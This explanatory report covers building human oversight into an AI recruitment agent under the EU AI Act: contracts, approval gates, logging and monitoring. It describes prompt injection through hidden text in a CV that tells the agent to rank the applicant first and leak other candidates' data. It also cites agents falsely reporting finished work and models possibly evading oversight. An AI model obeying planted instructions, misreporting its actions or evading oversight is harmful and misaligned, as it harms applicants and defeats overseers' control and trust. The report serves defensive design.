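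Token probabilities would help recruiters find close calls. If the recommendation is a single word, the model might assign 52% to "reject" and 47% to "invite", and the software could send that application to a recruiter. These figures show how close the model came to choosing the other word, not how likely it is to be right. A software company that can't get token probabilities can use a rough substitute, which is to process the same application ten times and count how often the recommendation changes, though this takes ten times the computation. Because this substitute exists, token probabilities are useful but hard to call necessary.

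Reasoning text is the most contentious item. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic returned summaries of it for their main reasoning models instead of the full text. A model provider can plausibly treat the full text as a trade secret, because a competitor could train its own model on it. The software company has no substitute for the full text, but it has only a moderate claim to it. Reasoning text does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and recruiters who trusted it too much could end up worse off.

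It should be easy to find out which model version produced each output. The software company can log everything it sends to the model and receives from it, but it can't see what happens in between. CERRE notes that system providers typically have no access to the logs a supplier generates behind its interface. If the model provider sends some requests to a cheaper model at busy times without saying so, those logs might be the only record of it.

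### What model providers require in return

Model providers publish usage policies that restrict what customers may do with their models. For hiring, these policies tend to require customers to have a human review the output. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in employment and other sensitive areas without human review. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids automated decisions that materially harm people's rights without human supervision in areas such as employment. Anthropic's policy treats CV screening and hiring tools as high-risk uses, for which a qualified professional must review the output before it becomes final. When Anthropic revised the policy in September 2025, it explained that these requirements apply to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses.

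Usage policies change often, so the software company should check the version in force when it signs and keep a copy. If its agent rejected candidates without any human review, the company could breach its contract with the model provider as well as Article 14. The provider could then cut off access, which would stop the agent for every employer at once. Complying with a usage policy is also not enough to comply with the Act. A recruiter who approves 200 recommendations in ten minutes has arguably reviewed them, but that isn't the effective oversight Article 14 requires.

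The policies may also help the software company. A model provider that allows customers to use its model for hiring decisions, as long as a person reviews them, has accepted a high-risk use. If CERRE's proposal on exclusions became law, that provider would struggle to claim that it had ruled out high-risk uses and owed no help.

### Contract clauses to seek

A small company will not get everything it wants, so it should decide beforehand what to give up. For the recruitment agent, a reasonable order of importance would be:

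1. **Permission for the use.** The model provider confirms in writing that the software company may use the model to screen job applications in the EU, and that it knows the system is high-risk. Without this clause, the model provider could withdraw access or deny that it owes any help under Article 25(4).
2. **A fixed version and notice of changes.** The model provider keeps a dated version of the model available, does not alter it, and gives notice before withdrawing it. If it has to make an urgent security fix, it tells the software company the same day.
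3. **Warnings about failures.** The model provider reports serious faults in the model without waiting for a question, including faults that came to light in other customers' systems. CERRE lists incidents in other systems among the information that suppliers could share.
4. **Control over running jobs.** This clause matters only if the agent runs partly on the model provider's servers. It should specify how quickly a cancellation takes effect and what happens to actions already under way.
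5. **Records.** Every response identifies the exact model version, and the model provider keeps its logs for an agreed period and hands over the relevant ones if the software company suspects a risk.
6. **A named contact and response times.** The Code's 14 days are too long in an emergency. Article 73 generally gives the provider of a high-risk system at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, so a reply on day 14 would leave one day to use it. (The Act does allow an incomplete first report.) Two working days would be a fair request for incidents.
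7. **Help with testing and the conformity assessment.** This would include the model provider's own test methods and results, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and enough access to run large tests before each release.
8. **Reasoning text and token probabilities.** These come last because the software company can build adequate oversight without them.

The contract should also cover what happens if the model provider can't or won't supply something it promised. CERRE recommends that agreements plan for this, since voluntary cooperation may break down just when a serious incident occurs. A right to leave without penalty would help only if the company has already tested its agent on another model.

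### Whether small companies can bargain for this

A company that builds on a general-purpose model may not get the information and cooperation it needs from the model provider. A large provider sells to everyone on standard terms and has little reason to negotiate with a customer that processes 4,000 applications a month. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *AI and accountability*, uses the phrase "squeezed middle" in its advice on contracts along the AI value chain. The phrase suits a company that owes the whole duty to its customers and regulators but buys the main component on terms it can't change. CERRE concedes that differences in power and information may prevent the parties from resolving every issue by agreement. A model provider that finds the demands excessive could also exclude high-risk uses, which would leave small companies with fewer models to choose from.

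Model providers also have some reasons to cooperate. From December 2027, a model provider that supplies models for high-risk systems needs a written agreement with the provider of each system and can be fined for not having one. The cheapest way to do this is to offer every such customer the same good set of terms, so a small company would benefit from whatever the large ones negotiated. Model providers also compete for business customers, and CERRE expects system providers to favour suppliers that support their compliance.

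A small company probably can't negotiate individual clauses, but it can choose between model providers, though only before it builds. It should compare several providers' standard terms against the eight clauses above and consider looking elsewhere if any of the first three is missing.

The AI Office could help by publishing voluntary model terms for these contracts, free of charge, as Article 25(4) allows. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the main rule but not to the sentence on model terms, which still refers only to tools, services, components and processes. This seems unlikely to prevent the AI Office from including AI models. The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 should also help. CERRE was still treating both as future work in June 2026, so a company that signs a contract this year should include a right to reopen it once they appear.

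### Hosting the model oneself

The software company could avoid much of this bargaining by using an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware or on rented servers. With a hosted closed model, the customer sends text to the model provider's servers and never has a copy of the model.

If the software company ran the model on its own servers, it would get most of the items missing from Annex XII. The model would change only when the company replaced it. The company could read any reasoning text in full, record every token probability, log every call, and halt a run by ending the process. It still couldn't explain the model's rankings, because the billions of numbers that make up the model would remain opaque.

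In exchange, the company takes on the work of the model provider's operations staff. Storing the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 200 gigabytes, more than two specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold, and the calculations need further memory. At 3,000 calls a day the load is modest, so much of the cost comes from keeping spare machines and having somebody on duty when one fails. The company also becomes responsible for security and for any filters that the hosted service would have applied to harmful inputs.

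The software company may also have nobody to ask about the model. Article 53(2) exempts publishers of free and open-source models from the documentation duty if they make the weights and information on the architecture and use public, unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk. Read literally, Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement between the software company and the publisher, because its open-source exception does not cover general-purpose models. A publisher whose model has a million downloads can hardly negotiate with each user. CERRE's direct-contract limit would relieve most such publishers of this duty, but it would also leave their users without help. Standard terms published alongside the model might satisfy the Act, and the Commission's guidelines should address this point.

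Open-weight models also tend to be less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about four months in May 2026. That is short compared with the time it takes to build and assess a high-risk system, and an average over general tests does not show how well a model reads CVs. The software company can measure the difference on its own task by running its 1,475 test applications through both models. If the closed model gets 4% wrong and the open one 5%, the open model makes two more wrong recommendations a day. The company then has to decide whether those two extra errors are worse than the risk of an unannounced change to the closed model, like the one that raised the error rate from 4% to 9%, which would add ten a day until somebody noticed.

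Where the error rates are that close and the company can run servers reliably, the open-weight model is probably the better basis for oversight. A company with four engineers and no night shift is probably better off renting a hosted model with a fixed version and keeping the agent's loop on its own servers. It could also pay a cloud company to run an open-weight model. It would then need no hardware of its own for the model and could move the same model elsewhere if the service is unsatisfactory, but it would again need a contract covering logs, cancellations and notice of changes.

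## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Once the software company has chosen a model, it has to decide how much the agent may do before a recruiter looks. An approval gate is a point at which software holds an action until a person permits it. The Act doesn't mention approval gates. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and leaves the provider to work out what this means for each kind of action. (*AI Agents Under EU Law* at one point attributes the requirement to Article 14(4) and adds adaptiveness to the list. The Act's text does neither.)

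### Listing what the agent can do

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the provider's first task is a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it affects. The paper proposes the inventory mainly to establish which laws apply. It is just as useful for oversight, because nobody can decide how to review an action they don't know the agent can take.

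The paper's entry for recruitment agents includes screening CVs, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews, drafting emails and holding a first screening by chat. The systems involved are an applicant tracking system (the database where an employer keeps applications), a calendar, an email service and an internal HR database. The software company needs more detail. For example, its entry for cancelling an interview should name the calendar the agent changes, the data it reads to do so, and the people affected (the interviewer and the candidate).

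The inventory should cover everything the agent's access allows, including actions the company never expects it to take. If the connection to the email service also permits deleting messages, the inventory should include deletion. A tool that runs any code or opens any website allows thousands of different actions, which are almost impossible to list properly. A recruitment agent can probably do without such a tool.

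If recruiters open only the top 20 applications, a low ranking ends a candidate's chances even if the agent sends no emails. The ranking is easy to overlook when deciding which actions need a person's approval because it changes nothing outside the employer's own systems.

### Sorting actions by harm, reversibility and speed

For each action, the company can then ask how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how soon the harm would follow. These criteria aren't in the Act, but they fit Article 14(3) well. Harm and reversibility are part of risk, and speed matters because an autonomous system can finish an action before anyone notices it. Context can change the answers. Moving a Tuesday interview is trivial for most candidates, but not for one who has arranged a sign language interpreter for that day.

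An action that is harmful and hard to reverse needs review beforehand. Review during the run can work if the harm builds up slowly enough for a person to notice and step in. Review afterwards is enough for mistakes that are minor or easy to fix.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly considers review after the fact insufficient for irreversible actions if the provider's risk analysis finds the remaining risk unacceptable. It also notes that the Act does not require prior approval in every high-risk system, because Article 14(4) requires only what is appropriate and proportionate.

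Spain's supervisory agency for AI is stricter. In its non-binding guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) usually recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many. It advises against relying on later review because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. In the guide's examples, a doctor validates each insulin dose that a system proposes, and an official validates each amount of financial aid, but neither approves the look-ups and calculations behind the proposal. The advice therefore seems to cover decisions like these rather than every step, which for the recruitment agent would mean 3,000 approvals a day. On that reading, it is compatible with requiring approval for each hiring decision but not for calendar look-ups.

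### How much recruiters can review

If each of the agent's 15 steps goes right 99% of the time, and an error in one step doesn't make an error in another more likely, the probability that a whole run goes right is 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86. About 14% of runs, or 560 a month, would then contain at least one error. This is compatible with the agent's 4% rate of wrong recommendations, since many errors, such as a misspelt name in a note, don't affect the recommendation. Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because a badly scanned CV could cause errors in several steps of the same run. The same number of errors would then fall in fewer runs.

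Having a person approve every action would be impractical, even with an error in one run out of seven. The agent takes 60,000 actions a month, and approving them at 30 seconds each would take 500 hours, the working time of about three full-time recruiters. Most of that time would go on actions like opening a file, while the reviewer would have only 30 seconds to check a rejection, which is too short to read a CV.

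Reviewing one decision per applicant at three minutes each would take 200 hours a month. That is 40% of the earlier total, with six times as long spent on each decision. This is still ten hours per working day, so the employer would need at least two reviewers.

These figures depend heavily on the three-minute review time. If a proper review takes six minutes, the total is 400 hours. If it takes as long as reading the application from scratch, the agent saves no time on this part of the job, and the employer will be tempted to hurry the recruiters. The software company should time some real reviews before it promises customers any savings.

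### What people do with approval requests

Most of the evidence on approval habits comes from programmers, who have used agents heavily for longer than recruiters have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, draws on millions of interactions with the company's models through its public interface and Claude Code, its programming agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

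The study shows what users chose to do, but not whether they caught the agent's mistakes. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so part of the change may be people adjusting the settings to suit them, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic also says the figures on automatic approval cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was a very heavy user, and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

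Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested whether people catch mistakes when approving actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

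Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approvals with the automated check, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. These low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, however, because they were the same throughout. In ordinary use, Anthropic found that users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Perhaps plans are wrong more often than single actions. It may also be easier to form an opinion about a plan than about one command in a long series.

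*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code, across 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The size of the changes stayed flat, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The paper attributes the shift to habit under a growing workload. Some reviewers may instead have learned when an agent deserves trust, and an approval rate can't distinguish that from habit.

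No one seems to have shown that these numbers apply to recruitment. If they did, gates on every action would use recruiters' time very inefficiently. The agent makes about 600 errors in its 60,000 monthly steps. Recruiters who caught 5% of them would find 30, spending nearly 17 hours on approvals for each one. Of the 4,000 monthly recommendations, 160 are wrong, and these are the errors that can lose somebody a job. Recruiters who caught just a quarter of them would find 40 in 200 hours, or one every five hours.

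### Approving actions or supervising the agent

The main argument for approving each action is that the review happens before any harm does. It also creates a record that a named person permitted a specific thing. Sirkkavaara's *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, argues for a recorded decision on every consequential action, because actions that look harmless one at a time can be harmful in sequence. An agent that reads data, exports it and then deletes it may have stolen it, although each of the steps could pass a safety check. (Sirkkavaara promotes his own open-source tool for recording such decisions.)

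In a reply, Remy Wehrung objects that this could lead to permanent pre-clearance of everything an agent does. He notes that banks don't review every keystroke of every employee. He would rather make providers justify why an agent had permission to read, export and delete. Sirkkavaara answers that banks do use software to score every transaction and send a small fraction to people, and that he has the same approach in mind. Both agree that a person shouldn't have to approve every step.

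Automated scoring can easily check that the recruitment agent is emailing the right applicant or scheduling an interview within office hours. It is less useful for deciding whether a rejection is fair, because that takes the same judgement that the agent may have got wrong. A second language model could look for doubtful cases, but it may well make the same mistakes as the first.

The case for supervising and intervening is that people stay more alert when they aren't answering constant requests, and can look at the run as a whole. Anthropic interprets its experienced users' behaviour this way. But supervision only works if the overseer notices the problem in time. A late intervention still helps programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but it can't keep a rejection from an applicant who has already read it. Anthropic makes automated checks the default but still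 recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's live services run on.

For the recruitment agent, it therefore makes sense to approve a few serious actions and supervise the rest:

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Can the employer reverse it? | Time before harm | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the application, look up qualifications | Slight in itself, but it can spoil the recommendation | Yes | Until somebody acts on the recommendation | After, on a sample |
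| Recommend rejection or interview | Serious: the applicant may lose the job | Yes, until somebody acts on it | Short | Before |
| Send the result to the applicant | Serious | No | Seconds | Before, under the same approval |
| Book a free interview slot | Slight | Yes | Hours or days | During, from a live list of bookings |
| Cancel another candidate's interview | Serious for that candidate | Only partly | Minutes | Before, under a separate approval |
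| Save notes in the applicant's file | Moderate, if later applications draw on them | Yes | Weeks | After, on a sample |

One approval covers both the recommendation and the message, since asking twice about the same applicant would only add another click. Cancelling an interview needs its own approval because it affects a different candidate, whose file the recruiter isn't looking at. If the agent proposes 100 cancellations a month and each takes a minute to review, these approvals add less than two hours of work a month.

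It seems worth having a person approve both invitations and rejections. A mistaken invitation mostly wastes an hour of an interviewer's day, but it can also take an interview slot from a better candidate. If 3,400 of the 4,000 applications end in rejection, reviewing only the rejections would save the company only 30 of the 200 hours.

### Keeping the limits outside the model

Recital 73 calls for constraints that the system cannot override. A recital only helps to interpret the Article and creates no duties of its own, but this one directly affects how an agent built on a language model is engineered.

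A written instruction does not reliably constrain an agent, because the model processes it as more text alongside the CV, the job description and the record of the run. Withholding a permission is more reliable. If the company never gives the agent permission to send email, the email service will refuse any attempt. *AI Agents Under EU Law* makes the same distinction and does not accept an instruction not to delete files as a security control. An agent that summarises emails should be able to read them but not send or delete them.

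*AI Agents Under EU Law* adds a reason specific to oversight. A model's training text contains many examples of people and organisations evading supervision, and further training may have rewarded the model for evading it. Such a model could avoid oversight even when its instructions clearly forbid this. The software company can't rule this out, because another company trained the model. It can build the gate so that the model's compliance doesn't matter:

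1. The agent has a tool for proposing a message, but none for sending one. The tool puts the draft and the recommendation in a queue.
2. A recruiter approves the proposal, changes it or refuses it. There is no button for approving a whole page of rejections at once.
3. The gate records the recruiter's decision and then sends exactly the approved text to the approved recipient, using a password that the agent never holds. If the agent has changed the draft in the meantime, the approval lapses.
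4. If nobody responds, the message stays in the queue and the software alerts the employer.

AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the action the person finally took. The gate can do this easily because both actions pass through it. It should take its record of what happened from the email service, not from the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a study in which agents reported finishing tasks that the state of the system showed were unfinished.

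Even with restricted permissions, an agent can do harm using the access it legitimately has, for example by booking every free interview slot for one candidate. Caps help, such as a limit of one booking per applicant and 20 bookings an hour in total.

The company must also decide how much of this the employer can change. AESIA lets the deployer set the level of autonomy and makes the provider responsible for building the mechanisms. This seems too generous to the deployer, since Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before release. The employer should be able to add gates, but not to switch off those the provider found necessary in its risk analysis. Claude Code lets users loosen its checks, and Anthropic reports that 62% of them had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

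### The "rule of 2"

The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published *Agentic artificial intelligence*, its guidance on agents, on 18 February 2026. The guidance concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, but its "rule of 2" is also useful for deciding which actions need a person's approval. Under this rule, an agent must not do all three of the following without human supervision: process information from uncontrolled sources, access sensitive information, and act automatically.

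One danger is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a document and the model treats it as an instruction. An applicant could write in his CV, in white letters on a white background, that the agent should rank him first and email him the other candidates' details. An agent that can read CVs, look up other candidates' details and send emails could do what the text says.

The AEPD describes three configurations that a company could manage:

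- An agent that reads uncontrolled information and can reach sensitive data takes no automatic action without human supervision.
- An agent that can reach sensitive data and acts automatically uses only information whose integrity and security the company can guarantee.
- An agent that reads uncontrolled information and acts automatically has no access to sensitive or personal data.

The recruitment agent has all three abilities. Strangers write the CVs, the CVs are full of personal data, and the agent sends messages and books interviews. The employer can't vouch for the CVs, and the agent can't assess them without reading personal data, so the company has to restrict what the agent does automatically. The approval gate does this for messages. The AEPD's wording also covers actions that take effect inside the organisation, which on a strict reading include booking a slot or saving a note.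 Having a recruiter watch the bookings and cancel them if necessary may count as supervision, but the AEPD doesn't specify how close the supervision has to be. The company can reduce the danger further by letting the agent open only one applicant's file per run, so that a planted instruction couldn't be used to steal data from other applicants' files.

(Accounts of the rule's origin differ. The AEPD traces it to a 2021 rule for browser security, while *AI Agents Under EU Law* traces it to the "lethal trifecta", Simon Willison's term for three properties that together let an attacker steal data.)

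The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum focused on cybersecurity, and passing it is little evidence that an agent's decisions are fair. An agent that ranked existing staff for promotion from verified records might pass and still get 4% of its recommendations wrong. The guidance also discusses Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting someone for a job very probably has such effects, which gives the company a second legal reason to require a person's approval before a rejection. That person has to actually make the decision rather than just click a button.

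### Continuing other work while one action waits

If the whole agent stopped whenever a recruiter was unavailable to approve an action, the employer would soon ask for fewer approval gates. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that the software track which planned actions depend on which others. When a gate holds an action, only actions that need the held action's result wait, and the agent continues with the rest. Once a person decides, the software checks the waiting actions against current conditions before carrying them out.

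The recruitment agent handles each application in a separate run, so holding one rejection needn't delay the other 199 that day. Within a run, the invitation and the booking must wait for the recruiter's decision, but the agent can still finish checking a qualification or filing the documents. If that check turns up something new, the software should add it to the proposal before the recruiter decides. When the recruiter approves an interview three hours later, the software must check again that the slot is free and the candidate hasn't withdrawn.

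The paper's rule would suspend only the branches with a "direct data dependency" on the held action. This is too narrow for recruitment, because candidates compete for the same interviews. Suppose a vacancy has five interview slots, and the agent's proposal to reject one candidate is awaiting review. Meanwhile, recruiters approve invitations for five other candidates, and the software fills every slot. If a recruiter then overturns the rejection, there is no interview left to offer. No data passed from the held case to the others, so the paper's rule would have allowed all five bookings.

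The software should therefore also treat a shared, limited resource as a dependency. It could hold all the bookings for a vacancy until recruiters have reviewed every application, which is fairest but may keep good candidates waiting for weeks. Keeping one of the five slots free until the last review is quicker, and will usually be enough if recruiters overturn only a few rejections per vacancy.

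## Enabling overseers to understand and monitor the system

Article 14(4)(a) requires the software company to enable recruiters to understand and monitor the agent, but it doesn't require anyone to explain how the rented model arrives at a ranking. The agent's capacities and limitations concern what it does with applications, so the company can measure them without examining the model's internals. Similarly, psychiatrists prescribed lithium competently for decades without agreeing on how it works, because they knew from trials and experience which patients it helps and that it can damage the kidneys.

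### Measuring the whole system

Model providers publish benchmark scores, which are results on standard tests such as exam papers or programming tasks. These scores are of little use to a recruiter, because many of the agent's errors come from parts that no benchmark covers. For example, if a CV has two columns, the software that extracts its text may merge them line by line and put the dates of one job beside the title of another. Even a model with excellent scores will then compare the job description with the wrong career history. The software company therefore has to test the complete agent on the task it is sold for. It should use copies of the calendar and email systems, so that it can also check whether an interview is in the calendar at the end of a run.

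The 1,475 test applications should resemble the ones customers will receive, with a similar mixture of occupations, file formats and languages. If they all come from the company's first customer, a bank, the results may not hold for a hospital. Two recruiters can judge each application independently against the stated requirements of the job, with a third to settle disagreements. Using past hiring decisions instead would count the agent as right whenever it repeated an old prejudice. The company should also report how often the two recruiters disagreed, because if they disagreed on 10% of the applications, an error rate of 4% depends partly on how those disagreements were settled.

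An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one type of application. Suppose 5% of applications are scans of paper documents, and the agent gets 12% of those wrong but only 3.6% of the rest. The overall rate is still about 4%. A random sample of 1,475 applications would contain about 74 scans with about nine errors among them, which is compatible with a true rate between roughly 5% and 20%. To estimate the rate for scans to within three percentage points, the company needs about 1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.03² ≈ 451 of them. It has to collect extra scans, then weight them at their real share of 5% when it calculates the overall rate. It needs to do the same for other file formats and languages that make up a small share of applications.

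For groups of people, the company should count wrong rejections separately from wrong invitations. The agent could be wrong about 4% of men and 4% of women, while most of its errors about women were rejections and most of its errors about men were invitations. Another useful test is to run CVs in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name. Suppose 500 pairs produce 20 in which the two recommendations differ. If the man's name does better in ten and the woman's in the other ten, the differences are probably just inconsistency. If the man's name does better in 17, it is hard to blame chance, which would produce a split at least that lopsided only about once in 400 such tests. (Swapping names doesn't detect unfairness that comes from other parts of a CV, such as career breaks.)

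The agent can give different recommendations for the same application because the software usually picks each fragment of text at random, weighted by the model's token probabilities. To measure this, the company could run 300 of the test applications ten times each. If the recommendation changes at least once for 30 of them, the result depends partly on chance for one applicant in ten. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the agent is accurate, because it could misread every two-column CV in the same way each time.

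The company should also construct cases it expects the agent to fail, such as a CV with missing pages, a diploma from a university that no longer exists, or a run while the calendar service is down. The model provider's warnings about general weaknesses are a good source of ideas. The results from these cases don't belong in the overall error rate, because such cases are much rarer in practice than in the test. They do show when recruiters should distrust the agent. The company can keep the whole test set to compare model versions later.

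### Turning test results into instructions for use

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also cover circumstances that may lead to risks to fundamental rights and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups and specifications for its input data. For the recruitment agent, the statements might look like this:

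| Test result | Statement in the instructions | Article 13(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of recommendations are wrong, give or take one point | In tests on 1,475 applications, the agent made the wrong recommendation in about 4 of every 100. | (ii) |
| 12% are wrong for scanned documents | For scans, the figure is about 12 in 100. Ask applicants for a text file where possible, and read scans in full. | (ii), (vi) |
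| The agent often undervalues qualifications from outside the EU | The agent makes no recommendation on these applications. It passes them to a recruiter. | (iii), (v) |
| The recommendation changes at least once in ten runs for 10% of applications | Some recommendations would change if the agent ran again. Do not rely on small differences in score. | (vii) |
| The company tested only English, German and Spanish | Do not use the agent for applications in other languages. Its accuracy for them is unknown. | (vi) |

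The company has described the agent's weakness with foreign qualifications and changed the agent to address it. It should also change the agent if the name test reveals a real preference for men. Describing that preference in the manual would not be enough, because human oversight does not replace the Act's other requirements. A general warning that the agent can make mistakes is also of little use, because it does not help recruiters decide which applications to read more carefully.

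In its guide to human oversight, AESIA refers providers only to the transparency measures for Article 13(3)(b) as the way to meet Article 14(4)(a). That seems incomplete, because Article 13 is about informing the deployer, usually an organisation, while Article 14 is about what individual overseers can do. A recruiter may never open the manual her employer received. AESIA's transparency guide is more helpful because it recommends moving from the general to the particular and adapting the language to each kind of reader. The company could write one page for recruiters and a technical annex for the employer's IT staff. It could also display each limit where it applies, so that a recruiter who opens a scanned CV sees the 12% figure beside it.

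### Recognising the failures of a language model

A language model can make mistakes in fluent, confident prose, without the error message or blank screen that often signals a failure in ordinary software. Recruiters therefore need to know what mistakes to look for, and the software has to help them find those mistakes.

The agent's proposal may include invented facts, such as a forklift licence that appears nowhere in the application. The company can require the agent to attach a quotation from the file to every factual claim, and use ordinary software to check that the quotation is there. The recruiter's screen can then highlight any claim without a matching quotation. This check won't catch a real quotation that the agent has misread, for example by taking "working towards a forklift licence" to mean that the applicant has one.

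Instructions hidden in an applicant's document leave other traces. The candidate may rank far above others with similar experience, or the agent may request something that screening never requires, such as another candidate's file. Software can also look for text that is invisible on the page by turning the page into an image, reading the words in the image and comparing them with the text extracted from the file. An instruction in visible text would pass this comparison, so unusual requests need a separate alert.

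The agent processes each application only once, so recruiters would not normally notice that it gives different answers to the same file. The software could rerun 20 of each day's 200 applications, with every action switched off, and show recruiters the ones where the recommendation changed.

The agent may also report work it hasn't done. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents did this. A recruitment agent might write that it has booked an interview for Tuesday at ten and notified the candidate, when the calendar has no such entry. A recruiter who reads only the message can't tell that the report is false.

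Like the approval gate, monitoring should therefore rely on the connected systems' records rather than the agent's account. After each run, ordinary software can fetch the relevant entries from the calendar, the email service and the applicant tracking system, compare them with the agent's report, and alert a recruiter if they differ. But the email service's records can show that it sent a message, usually not that the applicant read it, and a correct calendar entry is no evidence that the agent chose the right candidate.

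### What to log at each step

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Article 12 specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems.

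Technical standards should supply the details of logging for other systems, but they are late. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, while the European standard that builds on it was open for comment. The international standard provides the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the Act. A company that builds its log now should make it easy to add fields later.

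The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. If the agent reports an interview that never reaches the calendar, that counts as an event. Under the draft, a system is traceable if an authority or the provider can use the logs to reconstruct how it was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

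For each of the recruitment agent's 15 steps, the log should therefore contain at least:

- the run, the step and the time;
- the exact versions of the model, its settings, the agent's instructions and its tools;
- everything the model received, including notes from earlier runs, and everything it returned;
- the action the agent requested, and whether the software carried it out, held it or refused it;
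- the connected system's reply, and its own record after the action;
- the name of anyone who intervened, and what that person decided.

AESIA suggests many of the same fields in its guide to record-keeping and adds links between related records. These links are useful for an agent because a booking in one run may cause a cancelled interview in another. Logging the notes that the agent saves in one run and reads in another makes it possible to trace any drift in behaviour they cause. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

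The logs need little storage. At 50 kilobytes per step, 3,000 steps a day take up 150 megabytes, or about 18 gigabytes in six months. Articles 19 and 26(6) generally require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For irreversible harm, CEN's draft would require them to keep the logs until it is possible to identify and attribute the harm. That could take longer than six months in recruitment, where a pattern of unfair rejections may become visible only over many vacancies.

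Data protection law is a reason to log less, because the logs contain a lot of personal data. The company could keep the CVs in a separate store with restricted access and put only a reference in the log, provided that nobody deletes a CV while it is still needed to interpret the log.

The agent must not be able to edit the log. *Article 14 at runtime* also recommends linking the records by including in each one a short code calculated from the one before. If someone later alters a record, the code stored in the next one will no longer match it, so an auditor can see where the change was made.

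### What the recruiter sees

No recruiter can read 3,000 log entries a day. *Article 14 at runtime* argues that a log nobody reads, a dashboard of monthly averages and a review queue that flags every event all fail to provide effective oversight. Monthly averages can hide a sudden rise in escalations, which are applications the agent passes to a recruiter without a recommendation, for example because a page is missing. If the escalation rate doubles from 8% to 16% on one day out of 20, the monthly average rises only to 8.4%.

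The draft European standard on human oversight, which the German standards body published as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. According to DIN, the public enquiry on the draft runs until 7 October 2026. The recruitment agent needs all three kinds of measure, and its main screen could support them with:

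- the day's finished, waiting and escalated applications and the share of rejections, each beside its usual range;
- a live list of bookings, taken from the calendar;
- alerts about unsupported claims, hidden text, unusual requests, and reports that don't match the connected systems' records;
- a random sample of finished runs to review;
- the model version in use and the date it last changed.

When a recruiter opens a run, she should see a timeline of what the connected systems recorded, with the agent's own summary labelled and shown separately. AESIA recommends an interface that works for both technical and non-technical staff. In its example of a system for awarding financial aid, officials can see in plain language how accurate the predictions have been and how consistently the system treats similar families. The recruitment agent's screen could show whether applicants with similar experience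 received similar recommendations. Technicians need the same information, plus response times and error codes.

### Setting an alarm

Suppose the agent normally escalates 8% of applications, or 16 of the 200 it processes each day. If each application has an 8% chance of escalation, independently of the others, the daily number will vary by chance with a standard deviation (the typical variation around the average) of √(200 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 3.8 applications, or 1.9 percentage points.

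A common rule in quality control is to investigate any result more than three standard deviations from the average. The upper limit is 8% + 3 × 1.9% ≈ 13.8%, so the alarm goes off at 28 escalations, or 14%. Chance alone would produce at least that many on about one working day in 360. The lower limit is about 2.2%, so four or fewer escalations should also trigger the alarm, because an agent that suddenly escalates almost nothing may be making recommendations on incomplete files.

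The number of escalations varies more from day to day than this calculation assumes. For example, a hospital that advertises for nurses may receive dozens of foreign diplomas in one day, and the agent escalates all of them. The company should therefore calculate the standard deviation from several weeks of actual daily figures. If it is 6 instead of 3.8, the upper limit rises to 34 escalations, or 17%.

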